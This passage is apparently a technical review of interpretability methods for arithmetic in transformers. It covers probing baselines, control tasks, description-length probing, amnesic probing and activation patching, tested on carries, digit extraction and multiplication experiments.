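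Subtracting one score from the other can mislead, however. Imagine a deep layer that has discarded the digits and kept only the term (a − 4.5)(b − 4.5). A probe for ab would reach an R² of 0.17 on this layer and 0.83 on the digits, so the layer would look worse than useless, even though it contains exactly the part that requires multiplication. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this problem by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state together:

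gain = score(digits and hidden state) − score(digits).

Here the gain is 1.00 − 0.83 = 0.17, as it should be. Their own experiments concerned language. Simple subtraction gave the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the input layer, and the second layer 0.16. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20. The gap between the layers shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of it had come from information already in the input.

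Hewitt and colleagues' method can't use accuracy to show whether a model computes carries in addition. The digits alone are enough for 100% accuracy, so the gain is zero either way.

Even untrained layers mix the operands, and a probe can sometimes use the mixture to recover a quantity that the network never learned to compute. A baseline of separate digits can't show this effect either, so the control is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found that a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer, 96.6% from its second, and 96.3% from an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. Keeping the trained vectors is sensible in arithmetic too, because the vector for "7" may already reflect that 7 lies between 6 and 8. Any remaining difference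 in score then comes from the training of the later layers.

Hewitt and Liang's main proposal deals with memorisation by the probe. They assigned a random part of speech to each word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained the same probes on these labels. A language model has no reason to learn such labels, so they took success on them as a measure of how well the probe memorises words. They defined

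selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the MLP's selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real labels by just 0.1 points.

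In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that it is less clear how to apply this control to properties that don't belong to single words. In arithmetic, the researcher has to decide what gets a random label. If every problem gets its own, no probe can predict the labels of new problems, so the control is trivial. Assigning random labels to pairs of digits works better. For example, 7 and 6 in the ones place might always count as "carry 3". A probe that memorises pairs will do well on these labels if the same pairs occur in both training and test data.

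But this control doesn't detect the empty carry score. A linear probe with access to the digits can get every carry in addition right and will do much worse on random labels for the same pairs, so its selectivity will be high even in a model that has computed nothing. Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random word labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. In response, the paper questioned whether random labels guarantee that a model's hidden states contain nothing about them.

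A further approach measures how much effort the probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ask how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Suppose that Alice knows the carries and Bob does not. Alice sends the first batch of carries in full, and both of them train the same probe on it. The better this probe predicts the second batch, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. They then retrain on both batches and go on to the third. The total length is

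L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(batch i + 1),

where t_1 is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible values, and p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches gives to the correct labels in the next one. If the hidden states encode the carry in a regular way, the probe learns it from a few examples and the total is short.

In Voita and Titov's experiment on ELMo's input layer, an MLP probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the description length was, as expected, longer for the random labels (about 302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000). Description length also separated a trained network from a random one more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech, the trained network had an accuracy of 97.8% and a description length of 192,000 bits, compared with 95.7% and 294,000 bits for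 the random one. Description length is therefore a good way to detect an arithmetic probe that has memorised a table of digit products. It does not detect a probe that derives a carry directly from the digits, because that rule is simple enough to have a short description.

### Should the probe be simple or powerful?

Most of these controls assume that a probe should not do too much work itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite: researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, which measures how much the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the target T. Any probe gives a lower limit,

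I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average log loss),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T without the hidden state. A better probe has a lower loss and brings the limit closer to the true value. On this view, asking whether the state encodes the target or the probe has merely learned the task is a false choice. They also object to random-label controls, because the best possible probe for such a task is a lookup table, and they see no reason to penalise a probe for being able to memorise.

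Pimentel and colleagues prove that, given this definition, a network's hidden states can't contain more information about a sentence than the sentence does, and that under a mild assumption they contain exactly as much. In arithmetic, any state from which one could recover the operands contains full information about every carry and partial product, and even about intermediates of methods the model never uses, such as the 188 that Egyptian doubling produces for 47 × 36. A sufficiently powerful probe would find all of these numbers in any such state. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that perfect probes would teach us about language, not the network, and that researchers should work on defining how easy information is to extract.

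Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but not the aim. An encrypted document and its plain text carry the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain text is useful without the key. They therefore measure the information that a particular family of probes can extract, such as all linear probes. By this measure, a state that holds the digits 7 and 6 again differs from one that holds their product, 42. The measure doesn't determine which family to use, and they deliberately avoid naming a correct one.

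Belinkov's review also leaves open whether probes should be simple or complex. Some researchers had found that both kinds ranked the same hidden states in the same order, which would make the choice matter little, but Hewitt and Liang's selectivity scores could reverse that order. The review also describes a compromise from a second paper by Pimentel and others, which recommends testing a range of probes and reporting how accuracy rises with complexity. In 2026 Dimofte and colleagues still saw no consensus and reported results for both linear and MLP probes. Barez and colleagues favor simple probes where possible and advise caution when an MLP succeeds but a linear probe fails.

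That advice seems right for arithmetic, because the functions involved are so easy to learn. The table of digit products has only 100 entries, and an MLP that can read two digits could memorise it from a modest number of examples. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* includes a check on whether probes compute sums themselves. At layer 5 of a 26-layer model, MLP probes recovered the individual operand digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes could add those digits themselves, they should have predicted the correct answer digit from that layer too, but they did so only much deeper in the model.

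The check is persuasive for the amount of training data used. It would be stronger if the operands were as easy to read in the deep layers as at layer 5, because a probe might be able to add digits in one format but not in another. The paper concludes only that the probes probably refine partial and noisy information about the result that is already in the hidden state.

Even a simple probe needs the digit baseline, because a linear probe, the simplest kind in common use, can compute a carry in addition from the digits. The rule for the carry is a weighted sum of the digits with a threshold.

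### What a failed probe can mean

If a probe for the carry does no better than chance, the model may not represent the carry, but there are at least three other explanations. Barez and colleagues list using low accuracy to infer that a feature is absent among the inappropriate uses of probing.

A probe may be reading the wrong position. In Dimofte and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B's next move, trained at random positions, was right 66% of the time at other random positions and 75% of the time at the positions their method picked out. A carry may be available for an even shorter stretch. For example, if a model writes the lowest digit first, the carry may not be available yet at the equals sign.

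The model may also encode the quantity in a form that the probe can't decode. If it arranges digits around a circle, no single weighted sum of its activations rises steadily from 0 to 9, so a linear regression will do badly however many examples it has. On three-digit sums, a plain linear probe failed where circular and logistic probes succeeded. Carries could cause a similar problem if the model stored them in one direction when the answer digit is even and in the opposite direction when it is odd. The two cases would then cancel out in a linear probe, although an MLP could find the carry in both.

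Training can also fail because the probe has too few examples, too strong a penalty on its weights, or a held-out set that contains values it never saw. The probe's score on the training set isn't evidence of success, but it can help diagnose a failure. A linear probe that can't fit even its training examples probably has the wrong form or too strong a penalty. If it fits them perfectly but fails on the test set, it has memorised them, and more data or a stronger penalty may help. Belinkov also describes training a separate model to predict the target directly from the input. If that model also fails with the same number of examples, the task is too hard to learn from that data, and the probe's low score on the hidden states is little evidence about the language model.

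A probe's failure is easier to interpret when the same type of probe works elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the type of probe fixed while comparing layers and components. If a linear regression for a digit product such as 7 × 6 reaches an R² of 0.99 at layer 20 but only 0.83 at layer 5, the method evidently works, and the score at layer 5 is what a linear fit to the two digits alone would give. The product may still exist at layer 5 in another form, but it can't yet be read out as a weighted sum of the activations.

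## If a quantity can be decoded, does the model use it?

Even a probe that passes every control can't show that any later part of the network uses the quantity it decodes. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network that illustrates this. It takes three digits i, j and k, and its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies only the unit that holds i + j + k, so deleting the unit that holds i + j would not change any answer. Yet a probe can decode i + j perfectly, which suggests that the network adds two digits first and then the third.

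Geiger and colleagues chose those weights by hand. A more recent experiment found much the same thing in networks that had learned their task.

### A transformer that extracts digits

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, counted from the right and starting at 0. In base 16, for example, 300 is 1 × 256 + 2 × 16 + 12, so its digits at positions 0, 1 and 2 are 12, 2 and 1. A formula gives the answer directly:

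answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B.

The formula also suggests a procedure. One can find the digit of 300 at position 1 by computing 16^1 = 16, dividing 300 by 16 to get 18.75, rounding down to 18, and taking the remainder after dividing by 16, which is 2.

Three ten-layer networks, trained from scratch with different random seeds, answered 99.83% of the test questions correctly on average. Each test question combined a number and a base that had not occurred together in training, so the networks could not have memorised the answers.

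Linear probes then recovered every step of the formula, at layers that follow the order of the steps. At the token for D, a probe recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 at layer 0, the first of the ten layers. The R² for the quotient N / B^D reached 0.96 at layer 2, both before and after rounding down. For the answer, it reached 0.94 at layer 9, at the position where the model was about to write the last digit.

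A regression on the raw values of N, B and D scored only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotient, so both were much easier to read from the hidden states. But some quantities were almost as readable in networks with random weights. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score for B^D at layer 0, but on average no more than a third of that gap for the quotient at any layer. It follows that where trained networks scored 0.96 for the quotient, untrained ones must already have scored above 0.9.

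The small size of the task may help explain this. The probing data contained only a few dozen combinations of B and D, and the same combinations appeared in each probe's training and test examples. If the hidden state merely had a different pattern for each combination, a probe could learn which power goes with each pattern, even if the network had not calculated any powers.

### What reaches the answer

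If the networks followed the formula at the places the probes suggested, the output positions (where the model writes its two answer digits) would use attention to get the quotient from the D token. Darade and Thorat first tested this by blocking only that attention in some layers.

Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 barely mattered: accuracy stayed at 99.75%. Blocking layer 0 alone had no effect, but blocking layers 0 and 1 together cut accuracy to 73%, and blocking layers 0 to 2 cut it to 56%. With all ten layers blocked, accuracy was 32%. (A network that doesn't know D can still get many questions right, because one question for each pair of N and B asks about a position just beyond the number's leading digit, where the answer is always 00.)

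The output positions mostly read the D token early, whereas the quotient was easiest to decode a little later. This suggests that they may not have been reading the quotient, but the timing isn't conclusive because the quotient was already fairly easy to decode at layer 0.

Activation patching gave a much clearer result. The experimenters let the output positions read the D token's activations from a different run, the donor run, and left the rest of the computation unchanged. Patching layer 1 alone switched 68% of answers to the donor's answer on average, but only 43% in one of the three networks. They then patched this route in every layer, using donor runs that differed from the original in only one of the three inputs.

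The table shows the predictions for N = 300, B = 16 and D = 1, where the correct answer is 2. Its last column gives the results over all the problems tested.

| Donor | Donor's quotient | Answer if the route carries the quotient | Answer if it carries only D | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 200 | 12.5 | 12 | 2 | 100% of answers unchanged |
| B = 10 | 30 | 14 | 2 | 100% of answers unchanged |
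| D = 2 | 1.17 | 1 | 1 | 99.84% switched to the donor's answer |

Changing D would alter the answer on either account, so the informative rows are those for N and B. If the output positions had used the quotient from the D token, changing N would have changed the answer, and if they had used B^D, changing B would have. Neither change had any effect, so the output positions used the D token only to determine which digit to find, even though probes could decode much more from it.

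The networks might still have combined N, B and D elsewhere and passed the result on. To look for such a place, Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention routes that was enough to answer most questions correctly. The reduced network kept about 28% of the possible connections between token positions, many of them only in some layers, and still answered 93.4% of the test questions correctly. In it, N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes. Of the 18 connections kept in any of the three trained networks, 17 were kept in all three. Repeating the search with looser and stricter thresholds found no stable route that combined all three inputs earlier.

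The output positions must therefore do most of the combining, and the experiment doesn't analyze that final computation. Darade and Thorat say explicitly that it may still be structured and arithmetic. A network could even calculate B^D, divide and round at the output positions, using the formula in a different place from where the probes found its steps. They do rule out that the output positions receive those steps from the D token.

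The training data probably encouraged this arrangement. It presented N, B and D in all six possible orders, and in four of them N, B or both came after D. A token in this type of transformer receives information only from earlier tokens, so the D token can't hold the quotient in those four orders, but a route that carries only D works in all six. Networks trained with D always last might have made more use of what the probes found at the D token.

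### Why unused information is there to be read

Some decodable information is left over from the input. For example, a linear probe can compute the carry from the digits being added. Tokenization and the random mixing in an untrained network can also make other quantities decodable.

Training can also produce information that the model doesn't use, because a transformer applies the same weights at every token position. If the output positions need a transformation that combines N, B and D, the same transformation also runs at the D token, which can attend to N and B whenever they come before it. Darade and Thorat suggest that something like the quotient may appear there as a by-product. Training doesn't push the network to suppress it if it does no harm.

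Researchers had seen the same effect in language before anyone looked for it in arithmetic. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe of one network still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. When the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data, the accuracy was 82.9%.

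Much of that came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not the training task could use tense. This matters for arithmetic in pretrained language models because their training text contains numbers in dates, prices and page references as well as in sums. A quantity that looks like part of a procedure for adding may be there for some other reason.

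The same researchers also tried an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into half the strings at random, as noise. Probes could still detect the letter well above chance, though less well when the network had a smaller hidden state and so less room for irrelevant information.

### Deleting a quantity

One way to test whether a model uses a quantity is to delete it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from the hidden state, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

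A probe was 85% accurate at identifying whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. Deleting that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting detailed parts of speech, which a probe decoded with 89.5% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Part of that drop came from the number of directions deleted, since deleting the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%.

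Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much deleting a property harmed BERT's predictions. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries show that a quantity can be easy to decode and yet make no difference to the predictions. The result also depended on whether the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, as during its training. When it was hidden, deleting phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy slightly.

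Deletion can mislead when the task is addition. If a hidden state holds two digits a and b as separate coordinates and contains no carry, a linear probe for the carry uses the direction a + b. Deleting that direction leaves only the difference a − b, so the model can no longer add and appears to have depended on the carry. Elazar and colleagues checked whether deletion had removed other information by giving the deleted property back to the model and retraining its last step. This fully restored word prediction for some properties, but for grammatical relations between words it recovered only to 74%, so the deletion had evidently removed other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) keeps the logic of the test but uses methods intended to remove the target more precisely. Greater precision wouldn't help in the addition example,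 because the information about the carry and the sum lies in the same direction.

### When the model gets the answer wrong

If a probe finds the right value when the model gives the wrong answer, this suggests, but does not prove, that the model ignored the value. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion from a memory task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. The prompt assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, separated by filler text, and then asks for the first value. Models often answered "banana". When Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, made such errors, a linear probe on its last layer recovered the correct word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The paper describes the information as present but not used.

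*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample to the inference that a model has not used a decodable answer if it answers wrongly. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1, and let the hidden state hold Z exactly. The model gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of Z − 2, then picks the higher score. Option 1 scores either −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. On each of these errors, a probe can read the correct answer from the hidden state, but it could read it just as well from the scores. The information has therefore affected the output, though not enough to change the choice.

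The disagreement is partly about the word "used". Karim and colleagues define used information as what can be learned from the model's chosen answer, and by that definition the toy model uses none. If using a quantity means letting it influence the output probabilities, the toy model does use it. In a fully trained Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no detectable advantage in decoding the correct option from the final hidden state rather than from the scores. The same caution applies when a model answers 36 + 59 with 85 and a probe finds a carry of 1. The model may not have ignored the carry, which may have raised the probability of 95, but not enough for the model to choose it.

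### What a swapped carry should do

Blocking and deletion test whether the answer gets worse. With a written-out procedure, a researcher can also predict what the new answer should be. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers. If it first adds x and y and stores the sum in a known place, a researcher can run it on 1 + 2 + 3, replace the stored 3 with the 9 from a run on 4 + 5 + 6, and expect 9 + 3 = 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention. In their hand-built network, swapping the unit that holds i + j would leave the answer at 6, which shows that the output doesn't depend on the value the probe decodes perfectly.

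For a carry, the equations of column arithmetic give the prediction. Replacing the carry r_(k−1) into column k with a new value r′ should make the answer digit

(s_k + r′) mod 10

and change the whole answer by (r′ − r_(k−1)) × 10^k. Take 472 + 356 = 828, which has no carry out of the ones. A donor sum of 135 + 217 = 352 does have one, so swapping in its carry should raise the tens digit by 1 and give 838. The donor has different digits as well, which makes other outcomes easy to recognise:

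| What the patch really moves from 135 + 217 | Predicted answer to 472 + 356 |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 828 |
| The carry out of the ones | 838 |
| The ones column total, 12 | 832 |
| The tens digit of the answer, 5 | 858 |
| The tens column total, 5 | 758 |
| The whole answer | 352 |

Sums whose tens digit is 9 test whether a model uses the carry into the tens to work out the carry into the hundreds. In 472 + 326 = 798, adding a carry into the tens should turn the 9 into a 0 and send a carry to the hundreds, giving 808. A model that had worked out the carry into the hundreds separately would answer 708. In multiplication, the carry can change by more than 1. For example, in 47 × 36 = 1,692, raising the carry out of the ones from 4 to 6 should change the answer to 1,712.

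If every such swap works, for every variable in the procedure and every pair of inputs, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports the match between procedure and network on the pairs tested but does not establish that the match is exact.

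A carry rarely has a unit to itself, so researchers usually swap a few directions in the hidden state:

new state = h_recipient + P(h_donor − h_recipient),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, compare ways of choosing them for the carry in two-digit addition. At the best layer, the most successful methods reached an interchange accuracy of 46% in Gemma-2-2B and 65% in Llama-3.1-8B, two pretrained open models. Random directions reached 26% in both. Swapping the entire hidden state gave only 35% and 45%, probably because it moved other information along with the carry.

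### How a causal test can mislead

Patching may put a model in a state it would never reach by itself. For example, if a model stores digits around a circle, its natural states might include the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking one coordinate from each gives (1, 1), which is not on the circle, and the later layers may respond to it in ways that reveal little about how they normally work. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes the natural states might form, swapping single coordinates between enough pairs of them will produce unnatural states.

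A subtler failure can make an unused quantity look used. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, u and v. The model stores the carry in u, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read v, which normally stays at 0. If we swap along the diagonal direction between u and v, from a donor at (1, 0) into a recipient at (0, 0), the formula above gives (0.5, 0.5). The patch has moved v away from 0, so the answer may change as if the model used the carry.

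*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) credits Makelov and others with showing that patches can work through such dormant pathways, and notes that Wu and others dispute how common this is. Conversely, the paper adds, later parts of a network may compensate for a change, so a quantity the model uses appears to have no effect. So being able to control the answer is weaker evidence of use than it seems. Ravulapalli and Chadha raised one model's accuracy from 32% to 75% by pushing hidden states towards the answer a probe had decoded, but they note that this doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

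These objections apply only weakly to Darade and Thorat's patching. They replaced everything the output positions read from the D token with the values from another real run, so they didn't have to search for a direction that happened to work. Compensation is also unlikely to explain the null results with N and B. If the networks had a backup copy of the quotient that could override the patched one, it should also have kept the answers from switching when D was patched, but they switched almost every time.

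Swapping coordinates assumes that each variable has its own units, and swapping directions assumes that it has its own linear subspace, but the definition of causal abstraction requires neither. This freedom in mapping a procedure onto a network creates a deeper problem, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) identify in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, mainly that each hidden state still identifies the input and that some hidden state produces each possible answer. A complex enough mapping can then recover the input from the state, compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and select a state that makes the network give that answer.

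Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned even for networks that can't do the task. In one test, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to predict "Juana". Nonlinear mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to that only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. These results reopen the old argument about simple and powerful probes, this time for causal methods. Sutter and colleagues take them as an intuitive reason to prefer linear mappings but say they can't justify the preference formally.

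The nonlinear mappings did fail an important test, with low interchange accuracy on sentences whose names had not appeared while the mapping was being learned. The equivalent check in arithmetic is to hold out pairs of digits, as for a probe. Requiring linear mappings need not exclude digits arranged in a circle, since a circle lies in a plane and one can swap both coordinates in that plane together.

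### What probes are good for

Probing is still useful because it finds promising places to look with little computation. A ten-layer network with a dozen token positions has more than a hundred places where a quantity might be, and large language models have thousands. Darade and Thorat defend probing on these grounds. Their probes gave them a plausible hypothesis and pointed to the D token, so the patching experiments had something definite to test. Elazar and colleagues likewise treat a successful probe as the first step, because deleting a property only makes sense if one can find it.

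Probes alone are enough to answer some questions. Ravichander and colleagues point out that when a different system will use a network's hidden states, it matters what those states contain, whether or not the original network used it. Probes would also be a natural way to start studying what remains unexplained in the digit-extraction networks. If a probe could decode the quotient at the output positions shortly before the answer, the next experiment would be to swap the quotient there and see whether 2 becomes 12.

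## Do models trained to multiply compute partial products and carries?

A small transformer trained only on operands and answers almost never learns to multiply two four-digit numbers. Changing the training schedule or putting a space between the digits can make the same network succeed. Researchers can therefore compare a network that multiplies with one that fails, and check whether partial products and carries appear only in the successful one.

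### The same network trained in two ways

Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. In ordinary training, it saw only the operands and the answer, with the ones digit first. After 13 passes through the data, it got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. It was no better after 60 passes, and neither was a 12-layer network.

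The training data for a second network of the original size also included written working. For 12 × 34, the working consists of the rows 48 and 360 and their running sum, 408. After each training pass, the experimenters deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the operands and the answer remained. This network answered all 1,000 test problems correctly without writing any working.

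The two networks had the same architecture, so the first did not fail for lack of capacity. It lacked only the training to use that architecture. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, an account for general readers, mistakenly attributes the failure to the lack of "an architecture that lets it store and retrieve intermediate information".

Bai and colleagues tested which operand digits affected each answer digit by changing one operand digit at a time and measuring how the network's scores for the answer digits changed. In the successful network, the scores for each answer digit changed with the operand digits that determine it. In the other network, some of the operand digits that determine the middle answer digits had no effect on those digits' scores.

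They then looked for the column total t_k, the sum of the digit products in column k plus the incoming carry. At each position where the network was about to write digit k, they fitted a linear regression to predict t_k from the hidden state in the second layer, after attention but before the MLP. For columns 2 to 6, the regression's error was much lower in the successful network.

A low probe error is evidence of multiplication only if it is well below the error of a linear regression on the operand digits, which can predict much of a digit product without multiplying. For t_3, that regression would be off by roughly 13 on average. The ordinary network can't replace this baseline, because if it never brought the right digits to that position, a probe there would do badly whether or not the successful network had multiplied anything. Comparing the two networks gives good evidence that the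 successful one gathers the information needed for each digit. An error well below 13 would also be evidence that it had multiplied the digits.

### Where the digit products are stored

The attention heads suggest how the successful network gathers this information. In 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, with the digits numbered from the right as before, a_0 = 1 and b_0 = 5. The hundreds digit of the answer depends on three products of digits in its column, 3 × 5 = 15, 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 0 = 0, and on a carry of 1 from the tens column, which totals 16. The hundreds column therefore totals 19, and the network should write 9.

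In the first layer, each head mostly attends to one digit from each operand. It does this at positions scattered through the prompt and the answer, well before the network needs the products. When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer look back at those positions:

| Position the second layer looks back at | Digits that first-layer heads brought there | In 8,331 × 5,015 |
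|---|---|---|
| b_0 | a_2 and b_0 | 3 and 5 |
| b_2 | a_1 and b_1; a_0 and b_2 | 3 and 1; 1 and 0 |
| Ones digit of the answer | a_1 and b_0; a_0 and b_1 | 3 and 5; 1 and 1 |

These pairs cover every product needed to compute the hundreds digit except 1 × 5 in the ones column, which the network may obtain in a less obvious way. Bai and colleagues found similar patterns for the other answer digits. They describe the first layer as storing digit products and the second as retrieving them.

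An attention head can't multiply two digits by itself, however. When it attends to a_i and b_j, its output is approximately

α A_i + (1 − α) B_j,

where A_i is a vector that depends only on a_i, B_j is one that depends only on b_j, and α is the share of attention that goes to a_i. This is a sum, so it holds the pair "3 and 5" but not yet the product 15. (If α is one half, 7 and 6 give the same output as 6 and 7, which does no harm because the products are equal.) An MLP has to do the multiplying. The probe for t_k offers a clue about which one, because it reads the state before the second layer's MLP. Second-layer attention mainly adds up what it retrieves. If the probe beats the digit baseline clearly, the products must already have existed after the first layer, as Bai and colleagues suppose.

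The network's small size also limits what it can do with a carry. A head in the second layer reads the first layer's output at earlier positions, but the total t_2 = 19 first becomes readable after the second layer's attention. There is no later attention layer to move it to the position where the network computes the thousands digit. The network must therefore work out each incoming carry afresh, whereas a pupil who adds by columns works out each carry once and passes it on. The digits already written can help the network. For example, if the tens digit is 6, it needs only a rough estimate of t_1, because 16 is then the only plausible total.

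This changes the expected effect of an intervention. Suppose a researcher replaced t_2 = 19 with 23 in the second layer. In column accumulation, the hundreds digit would become 3, the outgoing carry would rise from 1 to 2, and the thousands digit would change from 9 to 0. In this network, the hundreds digit should change too, but the thousands digit could change only if the incorrect 3 the network had just written affected its calculation. Bai and colleagues didn't swap column totals or digit products between problems, so their evidence that the network uses these quantities is indirect.

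They also found that the successful network arranges the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. The ordinary network shows no obvious pattern. In the successful network, six wave-like functions of the digit account for 99% of the variance in the final hidden state and 84% in the vectors that represent the input digits. The same functions would account for about 56% of the variance in ten random numbers, so the 84% figure is less striking than it looks. The prism is a way of representing digits that any of the digit-by-digit methods could use.

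### Training a network to produce the column total

Bai and colleagues then used t_k to repair the ordinary training. They attached a linear regression to the outputs of two attention heads in the second layer and added its error to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the answer tokens + λ × average (predicted t_k − true t_k)²,

where λ sets how much the extra term counts. The network still saw no written working, but its accuracy rose from about 1% to 99%.

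This is strong evidence that a two-layer network can learn the task from answers if something pushes its attention towards the right digits, and it makes t_k a sensible quantity to look for. It doesn't show that the network trained on disappearing steps uses t_k. In the repaired network, t_k is decodable because the experimenters trained it to be, and the other network had no such target. Bai and colleagues compared the two networks' attention patterns and called the mechanisms similar but not necessarily the same. The repaired network had heads that picked out pairs of digits, but also a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once.

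Even the repaired network may not use t_k to produce its answers. The extra loss might have helped mainly by training the heads to attend to the right digits, which the network could then have combined in some other way. An extra loss on another quantity that depends on the same digits might have worked as well. One could test whether the network uses t_k by removing the direction from which the regression predicts it and checking whether accuracy drops sharply.

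### Moving a carry from one problem to another

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, ran a causal test on a carry. They trained six-layer transformers from scratch on a million products of numbers up to 9,999, including plenty with many carries, without written intermediate steps. The networks wrote the highest digit first. A network reached 1% accuracy when the digits were run together, as in 0123*0456=00056088. Three networks with different random seeds reached 89%, 80% and 78% when there was a space between neighbouring digits.

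A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. In the compact format, the hidden state at one answer digit has to both represent that digit and predict the next. A space between digits gives the model a separate position from which to predict the next digit, which Satariyan and colleagues call a prediction slot. They suggest that this explains the improvement, but spaces also give the network more positions at which to compute and may help it line up the columns. They propose separating these explanations by putting spaces only in the operands or only in the answer. Their compact result comes from a single run, although it agrees with the 1% that Bai and colleagues got from ordinary training on unspaced digits.

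Satariyan and colleagues found that the hidden states at a prediction slot in the best network formed a ring. After block 3 (the fourth of six layers), the states for column 3, the thousands column, lay around the ring in order of the incoming carry, which ranged from 0 to 30. After block 5 (the last layer), they grouped by answer digit instead. Problems with no carries filled only a short arc, as one would expect if the angle stands for the carry.

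To test whether the network used this, they took problems with an incoming carry of 10 and replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from a donor problem with a carry of 5. The donor's column sum s_3 was as close as possible to the original's, and identical in at least 90% of cases. If s_3 is 62 in both problems, for example, the original digit is 2 (62 + 10 = 72), and the donor's carry should change it to 7 (62 + 5 = 67). They counted a patch as successful only if the network gave the digit expected from the donor's carry.

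Patching the prediction slot for column 3 succeeded in 46% of cases after block 2, 67% after block 3 and 84% after block 4. At those depths, patching any other position had almost no effect. After block 5, success is guaranteed if the donor's answer is right, because no later block can change the patched state. The result after block 4 is more informative, since the last block could still have used information about the original problem from other positions to restore the original digit.

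Matching the column sums was essential. In a test on column 4, patching in the average state of the donor problems without this matching produced the predicted digit only 10% of the time, which is about chance.

Satariyan and colleagues also varied the difference between the two carries. If the donor's carry is 3 lower, the digit should fall by 3, wrapping from 0 to 9 if necessary. For column 3, the digit moved by the predicted amount in 95% to 100% of cases for every difference they tried, and the figures were similar for columns 1, 2 and 7. A difference of 10 can't test the prediction, because the digit should stay the same. They patched the same slot as before and left only the last block untouched, so it is odd that the success rate was higher than the earlier 84%. The new figures average two networks and compare the digit with the one the network gave before the patch, which may explain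 some of the gap.

These experiments still can't establish that the slot holds the carry. Two problems with the same column sum and different carries also have different column totals. In the example, the totals are 72 and 67, so moving the total changes the digit from 2 to 7, exactly as moving the carry does. Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using pairs whose column sums differ modulo 10. A donor with a column sum of 65 and a carry of 5 would do:

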